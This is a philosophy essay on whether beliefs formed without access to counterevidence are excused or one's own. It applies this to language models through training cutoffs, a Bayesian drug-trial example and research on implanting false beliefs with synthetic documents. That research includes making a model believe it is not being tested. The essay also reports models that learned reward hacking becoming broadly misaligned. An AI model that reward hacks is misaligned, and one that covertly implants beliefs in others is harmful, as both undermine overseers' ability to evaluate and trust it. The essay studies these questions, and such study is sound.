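P(p | e and d) < P(p | e)

where P is the probability on the person's total evidence. The requirement about being in a position to know makes a large difference. A report in a locked archive isn't a defeater for the doctor on this definition, however strongly it counts against what she believes.

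Counterevidence can stand in several relations to a believer:

- *Evidence she has.* The doctor has read the unfavourable report and remembers it.
- *Evidence she could easily get.* One search would find the report.
- *Evidence she should have had.* Her hospital rightly expects her to read safety warnings, and one of them described the report.
- *Evidence out of reach.* The manufacturer never released the report.

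If evidence is easy to get, the believer often should have had it, but not always. Nobody expects a doctor to read every easily found paper on a drug she never prescribes, and a specialist may have to keep up with her field even when that takes hard work.

Philosophers also dispute what it takes to have evidence. Simion thinks you have evidence of a table straight in front of you even if you are paying no attention to it, but not of a table in the next room, because you would have to go and look. Her test is what a believer of that type can easily take in, so a man whose prejudice stops him from believing women still has their testimony as evidence. In *Possessing Reasons*, Silva (2020) holds that a person has a fact as evidence only if they are in a state that represents it truly and not by accident. The two accounts could disagree about variant 1 of the drug case, in which the assistant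 has all ten reports in its context but ignores seven. If the assistant never represented what those seven found, it did not have that evidence on Silva's account, but it did on Simion's, provided that systems of its type can easily take in ten reports.

### Whether unseen evidence can count against a belief

Evidentialists judge a belief only by the evidence its holder has. Matheson's *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes the standard statement of this view, from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman in 1985, which says that an attitude towards a claim is justified for someone at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. How the person came to have that evidence makes no difference. Conee and Feldman accept that "justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions", so a doctor who avoided all bad news about a drug could be justified in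 thinking it safe.

Sanford Goldberg thinks that evidence a person lacks can count against her belief. In *Should have known* (2017), he argues that people sometimes should have known something even though they were in no position to know it from the evidence they had at the time. This happens when someone else has legitimate expectations of them that they could meet only by knowing it. In *Normative expectations in epistemology* (2021), he finds such expectations in professions, in institutions and among friends.

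Matheson retells one of Goldberg's examples, in which a married couple, Jackie and Jill, keep a shopping list on the fridge. Jackie goes to the market without checking it and buys only apples, which was all the list had said three days earlier. They also needed milk. Jackie's belief that they needed only apples fitted her evidence, but Jill thinks she had no right to it. Goldberg calls this *normative defeat*. Jill was entitled to expect Jackie to read the list, and if Jackie had read it, her evidence would no longer have supported her belief. Goldberg concludes that the belief was unjustified, although Jackie never had the evidence that defeats it.

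Matheson replies that this makes justification depend on events that have nothing to do with the believer's reasoning. He imagines Lenny, a lawyer who has not read up on the law affecting his clients' case. The clients leave a message at his office dismissing him, then call to rehire him before he has heard it. On Goldberg's account, Lenny's belief about the case becomes justified with the first call and unjustified again with the second. Matheson also finds it odd that, for Goldberg, evidence Jackie should have had can count against her belief but never in its favour.

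He suggests a second standard, *robust justification*, which a belief meets if it fits the person's evidence and she gathered that evidence responsibly. Jackie's belief is justified but not robustly justified. This seems a better description than Goldberg's, because Jackie reasoned well from what she had seen, and her only mistake was not to look at the fridge. (Jill, with no milk, may not care about the difference.)

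Goldberg supports normative defeat but has weakened one argument for it. Some philosophers defend the idea with examples that Gilbert Harman published in 1973. In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg points out that Harman used them to show only that evidence people lack can deprive them of knowledge; their beliefs could still be justified. *Against normative defeat* (2021) opposes the idea itself and notes that its supporters have typically relied on their intuitions about everyday cases.

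Simion agrees with Goldberg that evidence people fail to take in can count against their beliefs, but she thinks he is wrong to base this on social expectations. In a society where nobody expects people to listen to victims of sexual assault, Goldberg's account would imply that believers are not at fault for ignoring their testimony. Simion instead bases the requirement on the function of minds, which she takes to be producing knowledge. A heart that pumped orange juice at the normal rate would still be working properly, but lungs that took in no oxygen from good air would not. She thinks minds are like lungs, and malfunction when they fail to take up easily available evidence.

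Her account distinguishes two bad detectives. Greg glances round a crime scene and misses all the evidence. Dave finds the butler's bloodstained gloves and a written confession, but can't bring himself to believe that the butler, his friend, did it. Both investigate badly, but only Dave resists evidence he has.

Simion also holds that people ought to believe whatever they have sufficient and undefeated evidence for. This seems too demanding, since most people have plenty of evidence about matters they have no reason to think about. *Evidentialism and Having Evidence* argues that evidence obliges someone to believe only if they want to or ought to settle the question, and Begby stresses that inquiries compete for limited mental resources. But the objection has little force in the case of a doctor about to prescribe the drug, because she ought to settle whether it is safe.

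Professional roles matter for Simion too. If new research undermines the case for a treatment, a doctor who missed it loses her justification for believing in the treatment, but a patient who simply trusted her does not. According to Simion, this is because keeping up with research is part of a doctor's job. A hospital that uses an AI assistant to answer questions about drugs gives it a similar job, so a similar norm might apply to the assistant. But the norm might instead apply to whoever decides what the assistant can read.

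### Knowing that there is more to read

Nathan Ballantyne considers believers who, unlike most of those discussed so far, know that they have only a small part of the evidence. *Unpossessed Evidence* (Milburn 2023) discusses Ballantyne's example of Sammy, who read a dozen articles and a couple of books about free will as a graduate student. Years later she notices several dozen more books on the subject in a library, some of which argue against her view. Ballantyne argues that she has very likely missed a defeater, and that she has reason to doubt whether what she read was a *fair sample*, meaning one chosen by a process that gives every possible sample of the same size an equal chance.

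Milburn rejects both arguments. A philosopher who knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease has also seen very little of the medical evidence, but she has no reason to expect a defeater in the rest. Milburn doubts that fair samples are worth having. A random selection of writing on free will would be mostly mediocre, and Sammy would learn more from classics that specialists on both sides recommended.

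He thinks Sammy's real problem is that competent people have evidence she hasn't seen and believe it refutes her view. She can't dismiss them as she might dismiss a Victorian book claiming to prove that the earth is flat. This worry is more plausible than Ballantyne's because it depends on who holds the missing evidence and what they think it shows, not just on how much is missing.

Milburn's objection to fair samples works well for philosophy, where one good argument can outweigh a hundred bad ones, but badly for ten drug trials of similar size and quality. The conclusion from those trials depends on how many favored the drug and how many did not. A biased selection can misrepresent that balance just as a biased poll can misrepresent public opinion.

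### The drug case in numbers

Suppose a believer starts out thinking that the drug is as likely to be safe as harmful. Each trial has a probability of 0.8 of coming out favourable if the drug is safe, and 0.3 if it is harmful. Given the truth about the drug, the trials are independent of each other. By Bayes's theorem, the odds that the drug is safe after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand, here 1 to 1, multiplied by

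P(evidence | safe) / P(evidence | harmful).

If the believer takes three favourable trials at face value, this ratio is 0.8³ / 0.3³, or about 19. Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.95.

Now suppose she knows that her source will show her three favourable trials whenever at least three of the ten are favourable. From three favourable reports, she can then infer only that at least three trials were favourable. This is almost certain if the drug is safe, but it has a probability of about 0.62 even if the drug is harmful. The ratio falls to 1.62, and the probability that the drug is safe is also about 0.62 (the match is a coincidence). If she saw all ten results, she would also have to count the seven unfavourable ones.

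| What the believer has | P(evidence, if safe) | P(evidence, if harmful) | Ratio | Probability that the drug is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three favourable trials, taken at face value | 0.512 | 0.027 | 19 | 0.95 |
| The same three, from a source she knows is selecting | 0.9999 | 0.617 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| All ten trials | 0.0000066 | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.003 |

A believer whose credence is 0.95 is badly wrong about the drug, but she is reasonable if nothing suggested to her that anyone had selected the trials. If she knew about the selection and stayed at 0.95, she made a mistake with the evidence she had, and she could have corrected it without seeing any of the seven missing reports. An evidentialist can criticise her for this as easily as Goldberg can. Knowing that her source selects trials is an undercutting defeater, which should lower her credence from 0.95 to 0.62, whereas the seven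 reports rebut her belief and would lower it to 0.003.

Even at 0.62 she would be leaning toward the wrong answer, through no fault of her own. But 0.62 is far too low for her to tell a patient that the drug is safe for the heart. She could properly say only that the reports she has seen are weak evidence.

People often suspect selection without being sure of it. Suppose the believer thinks there is a 10% chance that her source selects in this way, and that otherwise it chose three of the ten trials at random. Her probability should then be about 0.87. If she thinks the chance of selection is 50%, her probability should be about 0.70. Her confidence should therefore depend a good deal on what she knows about the source. She should suspect selection more in a manufacturer's brochure than in a public register of trials.

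The calculation is also relevant to the dispute between Ballantyne and Milburn. On these assumptions, ten trials together support harm over safety if five or fewer are favourable. If a believer has seen three favourable trials chosen at random, the chance that all ten together would support harm is about 4%. If she knows that her source was selecting favourable trials, the chance is about 37%. Milburn is right that lacking most of the evidence is not in itself a reason to expect a defeater, but for evidence of this kind, Ballantyne is right to consider how the believer got the evidence she has.

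### When ignorance excuses

Lacking counterevidence could at most be an *excuse*, which removes blame in a particular case from someone who can be responsible. An *exemption* applies to something that can't be responsible at all, such as a thermometer.

Not having the counterevidence is a good excuse if the believer is not at fault for lacking it and had no reason to suspect she was missing it. Deliberately avoiding the evidence invalidates the excuse, and so does neglect like Jackie's. But failing to meet a legitimate expectation isn't always enough for blame. Goldberg describes Minh, a lawyer who researched an area of law thoroughly and a year later relied on a trusted colleague's mistaken assurance that nothing had changed. Perhaps Minh's clients were entitled to expect him to check for himself, and perhaps his belief was defective because he didn't. Still, that area of law rarely changes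 and he had reason to trust his colleague, so it would be harsh to blame him much.

Innocent ignorance also affects moral blame. Simion reports that the vast majority of philosophers who write about blame accept, roughly, that people are not morally to blame for a wrong if they are blamelessly ignorant that they are doing it. A doctor who harms a patient because she was innocently ignorant of seven trials is therefore not to blame for the harm either. Her ignorance does not excuse her if it was her own fault.

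Sometimes a whole community lacks the same evidence. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two ways this can happen. In an *epistemic bubble*, people do not hear outside voices. In an *echo chamber*, they may hear outsiders but dismiss them, because other members have taught them to distrust outsiders. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) explains that a bubble lacks what Nguyen calls coverage reliability, the completeness of the relevant testimony that reaches people from their wider community. This fault is in the network and can arise even if no one in the bubble has done anything wrong.

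In the drug case, someone in a bubble has seen only the three favourable trials, and her confidence in the drug would drop from 0.95 to 0.003 if she read the other seven. Someone in an echo chamber could read all ten and stay at 0.95 if she has learned that hostile laboratories would report heart damage whether or not the drug was safe, because their seven reports are then equally likely on either hypothesis. If she thinks the laboratories attack only drugs that work, every unfavourable report will make her more confident.

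People in echo chambers, unlike people in bubbles, have come across the counterevidence, but they may still have an excuse for rejecting it. Someone in an echo chamber may be reasoning perfectly well from what people she had every reason to trust have told her about outsiders. Simion accepts that a person in a fairly isolated community can justifiably reject good evidence about the climate if local informants with an excellent record testify against it. She adds that such cases are quite specific, and that the rejection becomes less justified as the person gains access to more of the good evidence. So whether someone in an echo chamber deserves blame depends mainly on whether she had decent grounds for her distrust.

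### Inherited correction and live correction

With language models, it also matters how anyone could discover that a claim is wrong. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) calls an output answerable to the extent that a mismatch between it and the facts can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. This differs from being answerable to other people for one's reasons. A bathroom scale is answerable in Reynolds's sense if its owner regularly checks it against standard weights, even though nobody expects a scale to give reasons for its readings.

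A language model gets some of this answerability from its training text, which reflects how people measured things, argued about them and corrected one another. Reynolds calls this *derivative* answerability. It exists only if the corrections were aimed at the truth and their effects survived training. A model trained on dense propaganda would also inherit the effects of corrections, but those corrections may have been aimed at persuading people. *Live* answerability requires a way for a new mismatch to affect what the system produces now. The results of a trial that ends after training can't affect the assistant's answers unless someone supplies the report or the assistant can look it up.

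Reynolds attributes these properties to an *arrangement*, which is the model together with whatever documents, tools and human reviewers are active for a task. An arrangement has *corrective control* if it can detect and repair a new error. This takes five things, which in the drug case would be as follows:

1. *Target access.* The new trial result reaches the arrangement.
2. *Detectability.* Something in the arrangement can register that the result conflicts with the claim that the drug is safe.
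3. *Independent checking.* The check does not merely repeat the original error, as a second model trained on the same three favourable trials might.
4. *Attribution.* The conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing.
5. *Effective uptake.* The arrangement can improve the answer in time for it to matter.

They also have to be connected. If a monitor correctly warns that a thermometer is drifting and everyone ignores it, the arrangement lacks effective uptake and so has no corrective control. A doctor who pastes the seven unfavourable reports into an ordinary chat may provide everything on the list, but only for that conversation.

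Training a model on answers that a program can check may correct many errors and leave the model better constrained. Once training is over, however, the model still has no way to tell whether a figure it learned has since changed.

Reynolds predicts that each new route will help mainly with the errors it can reveal. For example, access to medical records should improve answers that depend on guidelines, while a measuring instrument should improve answers that depend on a patient's present condition. Reynolds has so far tested the method of comparison only on simulated data, so it is unclear how well the scheme predicts what real systems do. The distinction doesn't depend on those predictions, because a model can know a lot about drugs from past corrections and still have no way of catching a mistake it makes today.

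Corrective control resembles a fair opportunity to revise a belief, but it belongs to the whole arrangement, and the believer may be only one part of it. If a hospital pharmacist checks every answer before a doctor sees it, the arrangement can correct a false claim about the drug even if the assistant never learns of the error. The pharmacist's access to the seven reports is therefore no reason to blame the assistant. If nobody provided a way to correct errors, the assistant has a better excuse, but the people who deployed it may be more to blame.

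### Owning a belief without being to blame for it

There is a good case that a belief is still minimally attributable to someone who lacks the counterevidence, though she may not be to blame for it. The believer who raised her credence from 0.5 to 0.95 applied her own standards for what a favourable trial shows. If she had also seen the other seven reports, she would have lowered it to 0.003 by the same standards. Her evidence would have been different, but the reasoning would still have been hers.

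A person's belief can be her own even when someone else controls the evidence she sees. A manufacturer that hides seven of a drug's ten trials may know that the drug is harmful, and it succeeds only because the doctor draws her own conclusion from the other three. The manufacturer is responsible for deceiving her, but she is the one who believes that the drug is safe. Someone might object that a person who controls everything she reads, and knows how she reasons, can choose what she will conclude, so her belief may look more like the controller's than hers. But the controller might not hold the belief, as the drug example shows. The objection would have more force if a belief had to show something about its holder's values to be her own, but minimal attributability doesn't require that.

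If many doctors each see three fairly chosen favourable trials of a different drug and become 95% confident that it works, then, on the assumptions above, about one in twenty of them will be wrong. They all handled their evidence in the same way, so it would be unfair to blame only the unlucky ones.

As Goldberg could answer, some people's jobs do require them to have more evidence than this, but they are blameworthy for lacking it only if they could reasonably have been expected to get it. Simion's account does not show that innocent believers are blameworthy either, since something can malfunction, as lungs can, without being blameworthy. Buckley holds that outsiders may stop trusting an innocently misinformed person, but grants that the person does not deserve blame.

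A more serious worry is that the excuse is too easy to get. Almost anyone with a false belief lacks some evidence that would have corrected it, including people who were careless or biased. The excuse therefore has to cover only the failure to consider the missing evidence. A doctor who could not have found the seven reports is not to blame for leaving them out of her reasoning. If she knew that the manufacturer had chosen the other three, she can still be to blame for telling a patient that the drug is safe, because that knowledge was reason enough to be much less sure.

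Missing reports can excuse an AI assistant for a belief only if the assistant can be responsible for its beliefs. If it is exempt from responsibility, it isn't to blame whether or not it had the reports, though the belief could still be its own.

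## Limits on counterevidence that come from training

Whether a belief is still a model's own may depend on how its training came to leave the counterevidence out, or to outweigh it. In the drug case, this could happen in four ways:

| Limit | What happened to the seven unfavourable trials | Did anyone choose the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff date | They appeared after the training text ended | No |
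| Selected text | They were behind a sign-in page, or someone removed them | Only if someone removed them for that purpose |
| Implanted fact | Thousands of invented documents that call the drug safe outweighed them | Yes |
| Post-training | The model learned about them, but raters preferred answers that called the drug safe | Perhaps |

Implanted facts and post-training go beyond variant 2, where the seven reports never reached the model. But people are most tempted in these cases to say that a trained belief really belongs to the developer.

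### Models that stop at a date

A training cutoff is easiest to study when it is so early that everyone knows what the model missed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, a language model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States, not because they wanted the model to have a particular view of later events.

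The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model, when asked whether a second world war was coming, answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and the nations had had enough of war. It hedged by mentioning "smouldering animosities" in Europe and possible trouble between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia. A well-read person in 1930 could have said much the same, and nobody would blame that person for not knowing about the later invasion of Poland.

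A current assistant could write the same answer if a user asked it to play a newspaper editor of 1930, but it would be acting, since its training text covers the whole war. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight from a modern model, just as a historian of the Munich Agreement cannot forget what came after it. Their Ranke-4B models were pretrained and fine-tuned only on text from before a chosen year. The cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), so the earliest version should know nothing of either world war. Göttlich and colleagues say that such models reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably.

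One answer about the war is not enough to credit talkie with a belief. A better test would be to ask it whether a shipyard should expect orders for warships in 1940, or whether a young Belgian should worry about conscription, and compare the replies with the forecast. The test would also have to allow for post-training, which drew only partly on period sources. Levine and colleagues first used etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books to teach the model to answer questions. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this makes its behaviour somewhat anachronistic, and an earlier version answered in lists after post-training. But there is no particular reason to think that Claude rewarded optimism about peace.

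Some text from after the cutoff still gets into the training data, because old books acquire modern introductions and catalogues give wrong dates. Levine and colleagues built a filter for such text, but the finished model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues tested the model by describing 1,025 events from after 1930 and asking what each event was and when it happened. It gave both the right year and further correct information for 0.0% of the events, and further correct information, with or without the right year, for 0.9%. For events before the cutoff, the figures were 34.5% and 53.3%, so poor recall alone does not explain the low scores on later events. Luo and colleagues' own model has a cutoff of 1913, and they traced its answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a series that began before 1913 and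 continued long after it.

These leaks are small, but they affect whether talkie can be excused for lacking counterevidence. If it could describe the division of Germany in one conversation and deny in another that a war was coming, it would have had some counterevidence, and the problem would be that this evidence had too little influence on its forecast.

### Text that never got in

A model can miss much of what was written before its cutoff. Nearly 98% of the text that Luo and colleagues used came from books in Harvard's library, and they note that their sources are mostly American and British. Göttlich and colleagues, reporting on a workshop they organised, similarly warn that what a historical model can learn depends on which documents survive, which are digitised and which languages dominate. A model with a 1913 cutoff therefore reflects what certain people managed to publish and certain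 libraries kept, even though nobody set out to give it their opinions.

Other selection is deliberate. For example, developers may remove text about dangerous biology so that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon. Gaps left by selection, whatever the motive, are harder to allow for than a cutoff. If a developer announces the cutoff date, a user can work out that last month's trial falls after it, but cannot use the date to discover that seven older reports are missing.

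Levine and colleagues also offer a way to isolate the effect of the training text. They trained a second model, listed under talkie-lm on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with the same architecture and amount of training computation as talkie, but on the modern web. If the two models give different answers about whether there was a second world war, the difference presumably comes from their training text. This resembles the case of the believer whose confidence in the drug would have fallen from 0.95 to 0.003 if she had seen all ten trials. However, she already had standards for judging a trial before she saw any results. A language model gets its standards from training too, so a large enough change to the text could alter how it weighs evidence as well as what evidence it has, though removing seven trial reports from trillions of words would hardly change how it weighs evidence.

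### Facts that someone put there

Researchers sometimes train a falsehood into a model on purpose, for instance to make it believe during a safety test that nobody is testing it. They then need to know whether it believes the falsehood or merely repeats it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call what they are measuring *belief depth*, and divide it into three parts:

- *Generality*: the model uses the claim in tasks that are only indirectly related to it.
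- *Robustness*: the model keeps to the claim when it examines its own view or when someone argues against it.
- *Internal similarity*: the model's activations represent the claim in the way they represent things it really knows.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Others were technical and sounded plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were about events shortly before or after the model's cutoff.

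Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. For *prompting*, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and they used the most effective. For *direct editing*, they used AlphaEdit to change particular weights so that the model would link cake baking with 450°F, say, instead of 350°F. For *synthetic document finetuning*, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents from a world in which the claim was true. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim.

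To test generality, they asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well on such tasks, but direct editing mostly failed. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Most of the beliefs implanted with synthetic documents survived, and some models tried to persuade Claude that the claim was true. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. A Qwen model with the cake belief noted that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

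The internal evidence was more mixed. Probes trained on ordinary general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true, whether they came from prompts or from documents. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 claims they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 to classify the one left out. These probes identified most of the false claims. With synthetic documents, however, they missed all the false events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Even where a probe can distinguish an implanted claim from real knowledge, the model may still believe the claim. For example, the invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that difference.

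The variety of the documents seems to explain much of their success. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions generated them. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect tasks. A recipe, an oven manual and a report on bakery safety each connect 450°F to something different. Editing the weights directly often changed one aspect of a claim without changing its consequences. A prompt doesn't change the weights, which presumably makes it easier for an argument to bring back what the model learned before.

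It made no difference to the model whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Clear and consistent repetition mattered much more. A doctor who gave a drug trial the same weight whoever had run it would be a poor judge of evidence, but her conclusions would still be her own.

Generality and robustness match two of the conditions for minimal attributability fairly well. A model that uses 450°F in code and budgets has a state that works across contexts, and one that defends the figure under challenge does not disown it. By contrast, the model with the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Because the model disowned the law when the matter came up, it would be wrong to credit it with believing the law. Internal similarity supports the causal condition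 less strongly, since a probe does not show that the state it reads produces the answer.

Other experiments show that implantation can be uneven. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed when they were asked about these subjects directly, but not in practical tasks or on loosely related questions. Training on liberal or conservative conversations had broader effects, including on a task that measured gender bias. The results may differ from those of Slocum and colleagues because the implanted content was different. It is less obvious how a view of the gig economy should affect a practical task than how a belief about temperature should affect an oven program.

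Models that learn to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored, can become broadly malicious. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by first training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned once they learned to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations predictably but do not easily override old ones.

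In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. They scored how often it acted on a new false claim without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the score rose from 9% to 86% after training on 10,000 other claims. The model still abandoned the claim under pressure more often than models trained on documents devoted to a single claim. A further round of training, which rewarded the model for using the claim without citing its source, raised the score on some tests. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the score harder to trust, because the training may have taught the model to believe the claim or only to stop mentioning its source.

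### What training on reactions can change

Post-training can also give a model something like a belief that none of the training examples states. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of depression and anxiety, which holds that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try. They asked whether training a model only on immediate reactions would also instil the core belief and its other effects.

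They used six core beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, they trained ten models of different sizes on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words that named the belief. The models then took a questionnaire with 96 situations, each with six replies, one for each belief. On kinds of question not covered in training, such as how to explain a setback, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, starting from the 16.7% expected by chance. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this shift.

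The size of the shift also depended on whose reactions they were. In one Llama model, it was 22.0 points when the model gave the reactions as its own, 16.5 when the same sentences were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

The effect on factual questions is the most relevant to evidence. When they had to answer, models with the "incapable" training did about as well as those with the "capable" training. But when they could also reply "I don't know", the "incapable" models did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both kinds had answered correctly. Training had changed whether they gave an answer without removing the information. Similarly, an assistant might have learned about the seven unfavourable trials but fail to mention them because of how its developers trained it to talk.

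Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses and do not claim that the models experience anything. The pattern is broad enough to count in favour of attributing a belief, and part of it remained when the models took on another role. However, Wu and colleagues did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence. If Helton is right that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs, we also need to know whether a model with the "incapable" training changes its answers after seeing a record of its correct ones.

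### The argument from manipulation

Some of these experiments look a lot like brainwashing, and they suggest a general argument against crediting AI systems with beliefs of their own:

1. If other people install a belief by choosing the evidence for it, the belief is not the believer's own.
2. Training installs beliefs in this way.
3. So no belief that comes from training is the system's own.

The second premise is true of the cake model, but it is much too broad. Levine and colleagues did not choose 260 billion tokens to make a model doubt that there would be another war. A developer who wanted an assistant to sound modest could accidentally give it the "incapable" pattern. Most of what a model learns from pretraining comes from text that people wrote for other readers and a crawler later collected.

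A defender could reply that it doesn't matter whether anyone had this particular belief in mind, because people still designed the system that acquired it. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues along these lines. He borrows the philosopher Robert Kane's idea of *covert nonconstraining control*, in which people do what they want, but someone else has secretly arranged what they believe and want. Courtenage thinks a machine's design has the same effect, since the designers decide what it will aim at and how it will choose. A machine that rewrites its own code doesn't escape, because it judges the changes by standards that came from the original design. He concludes that design permanently excuses machines from moral responsibility. (An excuse that applies to everything something ever does is really an exemption.)

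Courtenage makes an exception for companies, whose human members bring in beliefs and desires that nobody designed. He also concedes that a sufficiently general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. He compares this with Michael Garnett's view that people can be free as long as their educators' influence stays below some threshold. Courtenage does not say where the threshold lies. A language model's design seems to have fairly little influence on its beliefs about drugs. It specifies how the weights should change in response to text, and the text determines what the model learns about any particular drug. The design has much more influence when a developer writes 40,000 documents to produce one conclusion.

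Even so, Courtenage's conclusion is about responsibility. The person in Kane's example acts on their own beliefs and desires, and the example would make little sense if the beliefs belonged to the controller. The first premise therefore needs more support than his argument gives it.

Alfred Mele comes closer to providing it in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). He imagines Ann, a hard-working philosopher, and Beth, a colleague with a more relaxed life. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth Ann's values overnight. The next day Beth works just as hard as Ann and, on reflection, endorses doing so. Mele thinks that Ann governs her own life in this respect but Beth does not, because the new values *bypassed* Beth's capacity to control her mental life. If he is right, two people can be alike now in all relevant ways and still differ in whether they govern their own lives, because of their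 pasts.

Choosing someone's evidence need not bypass their capacity to weigh it, since a doctor who sees only the favourable trials still judges them by her own standards. Implanting a belief is more like what happened to Beth. Llama already had a view about baking cakes, and the researchers replaced it through a process in which the source of the claim mattered little. Pretraining fits neither description well, because it creates the capacity to weigh evidence along with the beliefs, so there is no earlier thinker whose capacities it could bypass.

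Derk Pereboom's argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) does not require an earlier self. He describes four versions of a man, Plum, who commits murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists directly control Plum's reasoning. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, strict training at home and in his community made him selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any version and the next, so he concludes that if Plum does not deserve blame in the first, he does not deserve it in the fourth.

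Many philosophers reject this conclusion, but even if it were true, it would not support the first premise. Pereboom sets up the cases so that Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons, and then denies that this is enough for deserved blame. Someone who also denied that Plum's beliefs are his own would have to say the same about everyone in the fourth version. If our world is like that version, it would follow that nobody has ever had a belief of their own, so AI systems would not differ from people in this respect.

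The same difficulty arises in human upbringing. Parents and teachers choose much of the evidence that a child sees, sometimes to produce a certain belief, and we still say that the child believes it. But a model in training gets only what its developers supply, while a child can also look out of the window or talk to the neighbours. Developers can also test the result, go back to an earlier copy and try again, which no parent can do. These differences make developers more responsible for what a model believes than parents usually are for what their children believe. They also leave the model fewer opportunities to find out that it is wrong. But Doug's belief was still his own, even though he also had few such opportunities because his community hid the evidence about climate change.

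Another reply is that a belief's origin never matters to ownership. Harry Frankfurt held a similar view about action. He thought that if people identify with the desires they act on, how they came to identify with them is irrelevant to their responsibility. Osborne's verdicts on Jane and Swampman support the same view about belief. Courtenage rejects views based only on a system's observable behavior, because hidden manipulation cannot be detected that way. Mele would say that Frankfurt is wrong about Beth.

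For minimal attributability, it seems right to look only at how the belief works now, because the conditions concern what the state does, what it causes and how it fits with other attitudes. A deeply implanted belief about cakes can meet them, while the shallow one about gravity does not, although the same researchers implanted both in the same way. A belief's history is still useful as evidence, since anyone who learns that a claim was implanted has a reason to test it more thoroughly. History matters much more for blame. Beth may not deserve blame for neglecting her friends on her first morning as a workaholic, and a model that meets every condition for answerability could have a similar excuse for a belief that someone trained into it.

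The first premise is therefore false as a claim about ownership. A narrower version, that an agent deserves no blame for a belief that others installed by bypassing the agent's judgment, is much more plausible. But it covers only some trained beliefs, and it assumes that the AI system has those beliefs in the first place.

### Whether a model can notice what is missing

Someone who suspects a gap in their evidence should be less confident, so it matters whether models can detect gaps in theirs. Models sometimes detect the gap left by their training cutoff. When Slocum and colleagues asked Llama about events after its cutoff, the original model declined to answer about half the time, on the grounds that the events were too recent. After training on synthetic documents containing false accounts of the events, it declined only about a fifth of the time.

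Declining to answer shows that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge only if the model declines mainly the questions it would otherwise get wrong. A model could say "I don't know" to every question without detecting any gaps, and Wu and colleagues showed that training can make a model decline more often without changing what it knows.

Selected training text poses a further problem because it gives the model an answer. If the text included three favourable trials of a drug and nothing else about the drug's effect on the heart, everything the model had seen on the subject would be favourable. A question about the drug would not resemble one about an unknown name or a recent event, so even a model that usually admitted its ignorance might give a confident wrong answer.

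The assistant might still have a more general reason for caution. Any large collection of medical writing includes discussions of publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones. An assistant that can explain this bias has some reason to doubt that three favourable trials are a fair sample, and so should be less confident in the drug. It can't calculate how much less, because it may not be able to tell that its view rests on three trials. But it can tell that the drug is obscure, which is a reason not to sound certain.

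### The verdict on variant 2

The manipulation argument is no reason to change the earlier verdict on variant 2. If the model consistently calls the drug safe and gives matching advice, the belief is its own, even if a manufacturer had the seven unfavourable reports removed.

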